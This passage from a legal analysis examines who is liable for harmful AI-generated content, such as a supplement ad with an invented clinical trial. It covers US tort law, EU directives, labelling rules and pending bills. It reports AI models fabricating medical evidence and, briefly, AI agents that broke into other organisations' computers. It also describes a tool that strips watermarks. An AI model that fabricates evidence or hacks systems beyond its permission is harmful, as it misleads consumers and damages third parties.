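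Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) avoids the choice between labels. It draws on the law of components and raw materials for several factors that courts should weigh:

- the relative expertise of the companies involved
- the point at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the setting in which someone uses the system
- whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk
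- how far each company took part in the outcome

These factors suit AI better than the word "material" does, but they leave courts much discretion. In the supplement case they point to both the developer and the app builder. The developer knows most about why models invent evidence, and one improvement to its model would reach every app built on it. The builder knows that its app writes ads, so it could require a source for each health claim at little expense. The developer should have foreseen invented evidence in advertising copy generally, though not this particular capsule or buyer.

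### Is the output a product?

Strict product liability requires a product, and courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. AI output can resemble the book, as an essay about mushrooms does, or the chart, as a drug dose does.

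Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product because the injured person blamed it for distracting a driver.

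Other courts may not follow her. In 2023 a federal court in California accepted that particular features of social networks could be products, while a California state court called Facebook more like a service. The lawyers Berbari and Laws point out that Tennessee's and Ohio's product liability statutes define a product as something tangible.

The supplement buyer is complaining about false words, so Conway's distinction between design and content works against them. Their lawyers would have to argue that the app's design is at fault because it presents text that only looks like evidence where real evidence should be. That is a fair description of the problem, but a judge might still see it as a complaint about content.

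In a later suit over a young man's suicide, Google made the broader argument that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). That argument has some force against a claim over a single odd sentence, but less against a claim over a tendency the company could have measured before release.

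### Is it speech?

Whether the output counts as speech is a separate, constitutional question. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where Barrett raised the question of whether people make an expressive choice when they leave a decision to AI.

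An appeal court in some future case may not share her scepticism, since readers also have rights and can learn from a text no matter who or what wrote it. The question matters less for advertising, though, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. A developer would therefore have a weak free speech defence for an invented clinical trial in a capsule ad.

### The case for negligence

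An injured person who sues for negligence avoids some of these difficulties, because a company can be negligent without having sold a product. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026 by the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends negligence as the main basis for governing the development and release of general-purpose models. Such models serve as speakers, tools and agents in many fields, and negligence is the most general and flexible claim in American injury law. Ramakrishnan sees gaps in product liability's coverage of open-source releases, private access and models that a company uses only internally. He also argues that negligence better accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to others.

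He proposes that courts let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He also proposes that courts borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a jury infer a fault from the way a product failed. An injured person could then take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety.

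The malfunction proposal would help the supplement buyer a great deal, because they would not have to find out how the developer trained and tested its model, which is expensive and perhaps impossible. A person who invented a clinical trial to sell capsules would be committing fraud, so the buyer could ask a jury to infer carelessness from the invented trial. The proposal would also be hard on developers, since even a careful one cannot prevent its model from ever inventing facts. Its effect would depend largely on how readily juries accepted evidence of reasonable precautions.

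Ramakrishnan also finds that liability perversely discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In *Garcia*, for example, research by Google's employees into LaMDA's dangers became the best evidence that Google knew of them. Ramakrishnan concludes that society needs regulation before release as well as liability.

An article in Lawfare argues for combining product liability with close review before release, as is done for medicines and medical devices. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the right approach to AI harms depends on the application and the type of harm.

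For component suppliers, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters less than is often argued. American courts judge most design defects by asking whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. They have also generally protected component suppliers from negligence claims for the same reasons they protect them from strict liability. Negligence does have one clear advantage in a case about invented text. A court could ask whether the developer had tested how often its model made up medical evidence, and what it did about the results, without first deciding whether text is a product.

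### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Earlier products, such as an app released in 2025, initially stay under the old rules. But according to the recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a substantial modification through an update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as a new release. Developers who change their models often may therefore come under the new rules quite soon.

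Software is a product under the directive whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A component can be intangible or a connected digital service, so a model that an app uses through an API easily qualifies. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the injured person can sue the manufacturers of both, as long as the manufacturer of the finished product performed or agreed to the integration. The injured person doesn't have to show that the model developer helped with the integration.

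Under the directive, the developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's maker. In the supplement case, it might point to the hidden instruction to "include a persuasive proof point". American law would also protect a supplier whose sound part went into a bad design, but the directive puts the burden of proving this on the supplier. The directive has no clear counterpart to the American rule on substantial participation, so a developer whose engineers helped to build a bad app around a sound model might avoid liability in Europe but not in the United States.

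The directive covers several other members of the chain:

- A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the consequence for businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand, which must answer for injuries without any fault on their part.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A European reseller of an American model may well be one.
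- A distributor can become liable if the injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request.
- Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can limit what they owe the injured person. They can pursue each other afterward under national law, but a small software supplier can have its customer agree in advance not to pursue it.

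A third party's carelessness does not reduce what a liable company owes, so the app builder would owe just as much even though the agency failed to read the ad. But the injured person's own fault can reduce the award, so the buyer could receive less for deciding to stop the medicine.

### Open-source models in Europe

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, that company is liable for its defects and the volunteer developer is not.

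It is less clear how far this helps large developers that publish weights. The recitals describe software with openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute, but some open-weight licences restrict use. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services might also be acting commercially. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial, even at no charge.

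### Help with proof

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and taking trade secrets into account. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, which might include some in the EU AI Act.

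In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, a further presumption applies if the claimant shows that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity and add that claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

A developer also cannot use the defence that a defect appeared only after release if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs its own model has that control.

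### Which content harms fall outside the directive?

The directive compensates only for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not give rise to a claim by themselves, and damage to reputation is not among the types of damage covered.

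Most of the victims described so far therefore get nothing under the directive, including the buyers of useless capsules, the pump-and-dump investors and the cardiologist falsely named in the trial. A person depicted by a nudification app might have a claim if the images caused a diagnosed illness, but not for the humiliation itself. These victims must rely on national law on fraud, defamation, privacy or negligence, which the directive leaves in place.

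The rules cover damage like the stroke, but under the recitals information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this approach in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

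A developer would say that its model's text is information too. The supplement buyer would answer that the AI system is the product, that according to the recitals software can cause damage when it runs, and that writing false medical claims is a failure of the system. The buyer's argument seems stronger for a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose, because the patient is using the software, whereas the supplement buyer only read an ad whose text someone had approved.

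They may have a simpler claim against the supplement company. Courts judge a product's safety partly by its presentation, so a capsule sold as a replacement for blood pressure pills could be defective even if the capsule itself is harmless. The company, which bought the ad, would then be strictly liable without any dispute about software.

### National laws

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into their own law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, and the new rules apply from the December deadline, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). The German law is the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability law since 1989.

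Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, as of December 4, the government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on November 12. The existing Austrian statute covers tangible things. A directive that a country has not implemented does not normally bind private companies directly, though national courts must interpret their own law in line with it as far as the wording allows. For a time, an Austrian injured by an AI app could therefore have a weaker claim than a German with the same injury from the same app.

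## Who must mark and label AI-generated content?

Unlike product liability, labelling laws apply before anyone is injured, and they usually divide the duties between companies. One company must put a machine-readable mark in the content, such as a watermark or signed metadata, and another must add a visible label for the audience. The laws differ most in what they require of the platform that carries the content.

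### Marks and labels under Article 50

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that places an AI system on the market under its own name. It must ensure that the system's images, audio, video and text carry a machine-readable mark, and that people have a way to check for it. The deployer, the business that uses the system under its own authority, must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

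These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

On July 20, 2026, the European Commission published its interpretation of Article 50 in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. They define deepfakes broadly, to include realistic people, objects and events that could plausibly exist even if they don't. A synthetic influencer testing a real product is therefore a deepfake, as is an AI image that makes a product look better than it is. Talking mice in a cheese advertisement are not, because nobody would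 take them for real.

A developer that only sells access to a model has no duty under Article 50, which covers finished AI systems. The Commission still encourages developers to build marking into their models. An app builder may rely on the developer's mark, but must be able to show that the mark meets the legal standard, which is hard for a small company. A builder can add metadata to an image after the model returns it, but a watermark in text usually works through the model's choice of words, which the builder doesn't control.

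Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice on marking and labelling that the Commission published in June. Google has signed it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

### Agencies, clients and hosts

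An advertisement may involve several businesses, and the deployer is the one with authority over the AI system. The Commission explains that authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which doesn't require technical control. An agency that writes ads with an AI app is therefore a deployer, but copywriters working under its instructions are not separate deployers.

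A company that commissions an ad from an agency is not a deployer if it doesn't decide or control "whether and how" the agency uses AI. But a company remains a deployer if contractors operate an AI system on its behalf and under its control. A supplement company that gave the agency a login to its own ad-writing account and told it what to generate would probably be a deployer, while one that sent only a product sheet and a budget would not. Many clients fall in between because they know the agency uses AI and they approve the drafts. The guidelines don't specify whether approving a draft amounts to control over the AI.

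Platforms and broadcasters that only carry other people's content are not deployers either, because they had no authority over the system that made it. The Commission "strongly encourages" them to preserve marks and labels, but it could not require this through the guidelines, because Article 50 places duties only on providers and deployers. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, separately requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and prominently marking deepfakes is one of the measures they may choose.

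A platform has more duties when its own tools generate the content. It may then be the provider of an AI system, and it is also the deployer if it uses the system for its own marketing.

### The supplement ad in Europe

If the supplement ad had run in the EU, the app builder would have had to mark the text. The agency might also have had to add a visible label, even though the ad had no pictures. The Commission gives advertising copy as an example of text that needs no label, but excludes copy with claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. This implies that a health claim can turn an ad into public-interest text, though a court might disagree because an ad's main purpose is to sell.

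If the duty applied, the agency could avoid the label only by having someone with relevant knowledge review the text and check its facts. An account manager who approved the text without asking about the trial did not meet that condition. The rule therefore lets an agency either label a health claim or check it, and checking would have protected the buyer much better.

The exception doesn't cover the network's headline, because any substantive change that an AI makes after the human review cancels it, and the network's AI wrote the headline after the agency had approved the ad. The agency had switched the feature on, so it was probably the deployer of the network's tool. The agency would then be responsible for labelling a headline that it may never have seen, while the network, as the provider, would only have to mark it. Deployers may rely on a platform's labelling tools, so the simplest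 solution would be for the network to label headlines written by its own AI, although Article 50 doesn't require it to.

The supplement company would have no duty under Article 50, because it hired an agency and left the work to it. This rewards advertisers for staying uninvolved and may discourage them from being careful. If a company's contract specified which AI tools the agency could use, and for what, that decision could make the company a deployer.

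The reward is fairly small because the agency still has to label the ad. New York's synthetic performer law, by contrast, can leave nobody responsible. The Commission also stresses that labelling does not affect whether content is otherwise lawful, so the company would still be responsible for the false trial under consumer law.

A bigger weakness is that the duty falls on what may be the smallest business involved. An agency with a turnover of €1 million faces a maximum fine of €30,000, which would be a small expense for a much larger client that reimbursed it. It would be better to require clients to ask whether an ad contains a deepfake, and to make clear that asking doesn't make them deployers.

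### China makes platforms look for AI content

China imposes duties on almost everyone who handles AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025 that took effect on September 1. Companies that offer AI generation services must add a visible label to content that could confuse or mislead the public. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

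A user can ask for a version without the visible label. The company must then make clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it as such. The measures also forbid maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding a label, or giving others the tools to do so.

Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded content, and what they tell viewers depends on the evidence:

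- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata contains no label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects AI generation.

App stores also have to ask whether an app generates content, and if it does, check the app's labelling.

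The third category is the most useful because it lets a platform catch content that has lost its mark, which it would miss if it read only metadata. It is also the riskiest, because the platform must judge the content itself, and a mistake could harm a photographer whose pictures are real. The graded wording reduces that harm, though many viewers will probably read "suspected" as "fake".

### California makes platforms pass on what they find

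California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and the act took effect on August 2, 2026. The legislature has amended it twice, and the second amendment, SB 1000, was enacted and took effect on September 30, 2026.

The act originally covered only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a small ad-writing app that makes images is now covered if the public in California can use it. According to the text reprinted by CalMatters (2026), a provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure lists the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The provider must also offer a free tool that checks for it. Unlike the European and Chinese rules, California's don't require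 a mark in text, so they would not have covered the supplement ad.

Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, was concerned that such labels lead people to assume unlabelled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). Becker also described a gap between the earlier laws, in that platforms would have to read only marks in standard formats, while generators might use other formats. SB 1000 therefore requires the hidden disclosures to comply with, or work with, widely recognised industry standards.

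Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes what the law also requires when a provider licenses its system to another company. The provider must tell the licensee about its duties. If it knows that the licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider must end the licence or send the licensee a notice within 72 hours. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee doesn't, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general.

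The provider has no duty to monitor its licensees. This spares providers from policing thousands of customers, but a provider that doesn't monitor them will rarely know enough to be required to act.

From January 1, 2027, the act covers platforms that had more than 2 million unique monthly users in the previous 12 months, including social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and search engines. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), these platforms must detect standard provenance data, show it to users and let them view or download it, and must not remove it. Websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that omits the required disclosures, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The act covers makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028, so that real photographs can carry marks too.

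| Party | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of the app that generates the content | Mark images, audio, video and text; provide a means of detection | Add hidden labels, and visible ones where content could mislead | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio; offer a free checking tool |
| Business that uses the app | Label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Declare AI content when posting it | No general duty; must label ads that prominently feature synthetic performers, probably from January 2027 |
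| Platform | No Article 50 duty for other people's content | Check metadata; label confirmed, possible and suspected AI content | From January 2027, detect, show and preserve standard provenance data |
| App store or model-download site | No specific Article 50 duty | App stores check apps' labelling | From January 2027, download sites may not knowingly offer systems that omit the disclosures |

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers and platforms, according to TechInformed, which described the act shortly before SB 1000 passed. A platform that removed marks for a month could therefore owe $150,000 for a single continuing violation. That would be a small sum for a large social network, but it might have thousands of violations if courts counted each file.

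### Do marks reach the viewer?

In October 2025, before any of the European or Californian duties applied, the Washington Post tested eight social platforms by uploading a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora. Sora's files carried Content Credentials, a widely used form of signed metadata. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where most people would not look.

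Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled about 30% of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, even though neither needed another firm's cooperation to recognise it.

Both tests measured what viewers saw, so they don't show how often platforms ignored a mark that survived in the file. They are also more than a year old, and platforms have since had reason to prepare for California's deadline. But they undermine the assumption behind the EU's approach, that platforms will pass marks on if regulators encourage them to.

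Some AI-generated content is never marked in the first place. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. That was before the EU's marking duty applied, so the share should now be higher, at least among companies that regulators can reach.

Marks can also disappear before content reaches its audience. Taking a screenshot or converting a file to another format can remove its metadata. TechInformed reports that the organisation behind Content Credentials acknowledges that people can remove the metadata and recommends combining it with an invisible watermark that can lead back to a stored copy. Watermarks tend to survive ordinary copying better than metadata because they are part of the image or sound itself. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Becker's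 warning that some marking methods cannot yet withstand file compression, added noise or deliberate attacks.

Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built UnMarker, a tool that removes watermarks from images without access to the watermarking system or its detector. After an attack, even the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable in only 43% of images. Marks are therefore much more useful for telling people that an ordinary ad is AI-generated than for catching fraud. Legitimate agencies have little reason to remove a watermark, but people running a fake investment ad would want to, and could also avoid watermarks by using an open model that doesn't add them.

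### What a missing mark can show

A missing mark on a harmful image proves very little about who is at fault. The image may be a real photograph. If AI made it, the app may have failed to mark it, the agency's editing software may have dropped the metadata, the network may have removed the metadata during upload, or a stranger may have taken a screenshot. Only some of these break a rule, and a different company would be responsible for each of those.

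Comparing copies can help show where the mark was lost. If the file that the agency downloaded from the app has no mark, the network can't have removed it, and the app builder needs to explain why it's missing. If that file has a mark and the published copy does not, the mark was lost later. A lawyer can also upload a freshly marked file to the same network and check whether the mark survives. These tests work only if someone kept the original and the network hasn't changed its software since. Text is harder to test because rewriting a sentence can destroy a watermark, and the supplement network's AI rewrote the headline completely.

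A mark that does survive is better evidence, but its value depends on the law that required it. California's disclosure names the provider and the system version, so an injured person would at least know where to request records. The EU doesn't require a full history of the content, and the Commission advises against processing information about the content's creator for marking purposes, to protect privacy. A European mark might therefore establish only that some AI system was involved. Neither kind of mark shows who chose to publish the content or whether its claims are true, and a forger may be able to add a mark to a real photograph.

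Even clear proof that a company broke a labelling rule would do little to help the person who had the stroke, because they would still have to show that the missing mark or label contributed to their injury. A hidden mark would not have changed what they saw. If a visible label was missing, they would have to persuade a court that they would have kept taking their pills if they had seen the words "AI-generated".

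## What do AI laws and proposals say about the chain as a whole?

Besides labelling, AI laws cover what the companies in the chain must tell each other and who takes on the legal duties when one of them changes a system. A growing number of bills also address who pays when someone is hurt.

### What developers must tell builders in the EU

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to any business that intends to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must be detailed enough for that business to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet its own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source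 licence are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

The reasoning is sound, since a builder can't control a risk it doesn't know about. But the annex doesn't expressly require developers to report how often a model invents facts, which is what the builder of an ad-writing app most needs to know. The duty also doesn't extend beyond the builder. In the supplement case, the app's maker could demand the documentation, but the supplement company could not, and neither could the agency that approved the ad, because it only used the app.

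### The company that changes a system becomes its provider

Article 25 covers high-risk systems, which are mainly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit, or as safety components of regulated products. The provider of such a system has the heaviest duties under the Act, including risk management, record-keeping and checks before release. Another company takes over those duties if it does any of the following:

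- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

If a recruitment firm buys a general office chatbot and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original maker is no longer the provider of that version, but it must cooperate and supply the information and technical access the firm can reasonably expect.

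This rule puts the duties on the company that created the new risk, and it stops a firm from selling a system under its own brand and then blaming an unknown supplier. But the new provider may be much less able to carry out the duties than the original provider. The original provider can also escape its duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the recruitment firm would then have to carry out all the duties without the original provider's help.

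The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). They wouldn't affect the supplement ad anyway, because writing advertisements is not a high-risk use.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law for that purpose in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people suing for negligence under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had influenced the AI's output, so that claimants did not have to trace the connection through the software.

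The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with physical injuries can still use the new Product Liability Directive, which has its own rules to help them prove their claims. The withdrawal matters more to people that directive doesn't cover, such as the falsely named cardiologist.

The proposal would probably have done little for the supplement buyer. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption applied only if a court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. The recitals also excluded harm that followed from a person's assessment and action when the AI had only supplied information or advice. This exclusion would have covered the agency, because its account manager approved the ad. Nobody reviewed the network's headline, but the network could have argued that the harm followed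 from the buyer's own decision to stop the medicine after reading it.

### California rules out one excuse

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present other defences, evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault.

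Air Canada tried that kind of argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), claiming that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected it (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Most American judges would probably have rejected it too, so AB 316 mainly spares claimants the expense of arguing about it.

The statute doesn't create a new claim or decide how companies share a loss. A developer can't argue that its model acted on its own, but it can make nearly the same point by arguing that nobody could have foreseen that the model would invent this particular trial. Courts will have to distinguish the forbidden argument about autonomy from the permitted one about foreseeability.

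In the supplement case, AB 316 would apply to the model developer, the app builder, the agency and the network if a California court heard the claim. It is less certain to apply to the reseller, which may only have passed requests along. The network could not argue in its defense that its software wrote the headline without human involvement. It could still blame the agency's text, and the buyer would still have to prove that the network was careless.

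### Colorado divides fault, but not for advertising

In 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad American AI laws, then replaced it before it took effect. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, which the privacy advocacy group EPIC published before the governor signed the new version, the revision removed developers' and deployers' duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also removed deployers' duties to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems.

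Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Deployers must notify the people affected and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain what part the system played.

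The law's most distinctive provision covers successful discrimination claims under existing state law. The court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. So an employer that repurposes a scheduling tool for hiring is solely liable. But a developer can't avoid liability just by writing a narrow manual, because the uses it marketed also count.

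The law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for another company's discrimination. Large developers therefore can't use their bargaining power to pass that liability to small customers, although either side may still buy insurance.

The law gives general-purpose developers more protection. The maker of a component does not count as a developer if someone builds it into a decision-making system without the maker's actual knowledge. This rule has the same drawback as the knowledge condition in New York's synthetic performer law, because a developer that sells through resellers and never asks about their customers is safer from liability than one that asks.

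None of this would help the supplement buyer, because the law expressly excludes advertising, marketing, search and content moderation. That exclusion covers both the writing of the ad and the network's choice to show it to older users. One of the law's disclosure rules would be useful in advertising, though. It lets a person who receives an unfavourable decision request the name and version of the system and the name of its developer. The supplement buyer has no comparable right and would probably have to sue just to learn which app the agency had used.

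Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice and documentation duties, and until 2030 companies will generally have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses needed at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this doesn't bind anyone later.

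### A federal bill that makes AI a product

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would change the supplement case more than any of these laws. It would create a federal claim against developers of AI systems and define those systems as products, which would end the argument over whether software counts as one. The senators say this would encourage companies to design their systems safely instead of rushing them to market (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

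Under the bill, an injured person could win by proving that the developer was careless in designing the system or warning about it. They could also win without proving carelessness if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A court could infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. This resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan would apply to negligence claims. The supplement buyer would argue that an honest brief doesn't normally produce a fake clinical trial unless something is wrong with the software.

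The bill also defines harm much more broadly than product liability law usually does, including financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress. The falsely named cardiologist could therefore sue, as could people who only lost money on the capsules.

Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The agency did neither, since it used the app as the builder intended. State negligence law would still apply to the agency's careless review, and the bill would override that law only where the two conflict.

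Under one unusual rule, if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer "may be held liable to the same extent" and can then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, the court must dismiss the case against a deployer that did nothing wrong itself. Some states' product liability laws treat retailers similarly. The rule gives businesses a reason to buy from developers that can pay, and makes it less likely that an injured person will have nobody to sue. It could be very hard on a small agency that chose an app from a start-up that later failed.

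The bill's main weakness is that it is written for one developer and one deployer, yet it defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. In the supplement case, that definition fits the model developer, the app builder and the network, whose AI wrote the headline. The bill doesn't explain how to divide the loss among three developers, or whether the agency must stand in for the app builder when the model developer has plenty of money. Where a developer and a deployer are both at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is contradictory, because joint and several liability makes each party liable for the whole loss, while the rest of the phrase limits each to its own share.

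The network would also still rely on Section 230, and the bill has no section on it. BillTrack50 (2025), a legislative tracking service, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025.

### The 2026 proposals on agents and advanced models

More recent bills respond mainly to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Hawley first proposed making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that by October 1 Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both companies and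 users criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

According to a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main US federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

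The developer's standard depends on what the developer knows about its own system, while the standard in the FTC's Rytr order depends on what a company knows about its customer. The Hawley-Murphy bill covers only hacking, so it doesn't affect the supplement case. But if lawmakers applied the same standard to false health claims, the model developer would be in a much weaker position, because it knows that its model can invent medical studies. The case would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

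The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are hard to apply to AI because they often require proof of intent, a standard written for people. He thought that state injury law and the FTC's powers could already support civil claims, but he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of the subcommittee's Republicans were more worried about falling behind China. The White House had just announced safety commitments by AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding", but a moral commitment gives an injured person no grounds to sue.

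Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Those third parties would presumably include the supplement buyer. In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the proposal as draft legislation.

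### Could Congress override the states?

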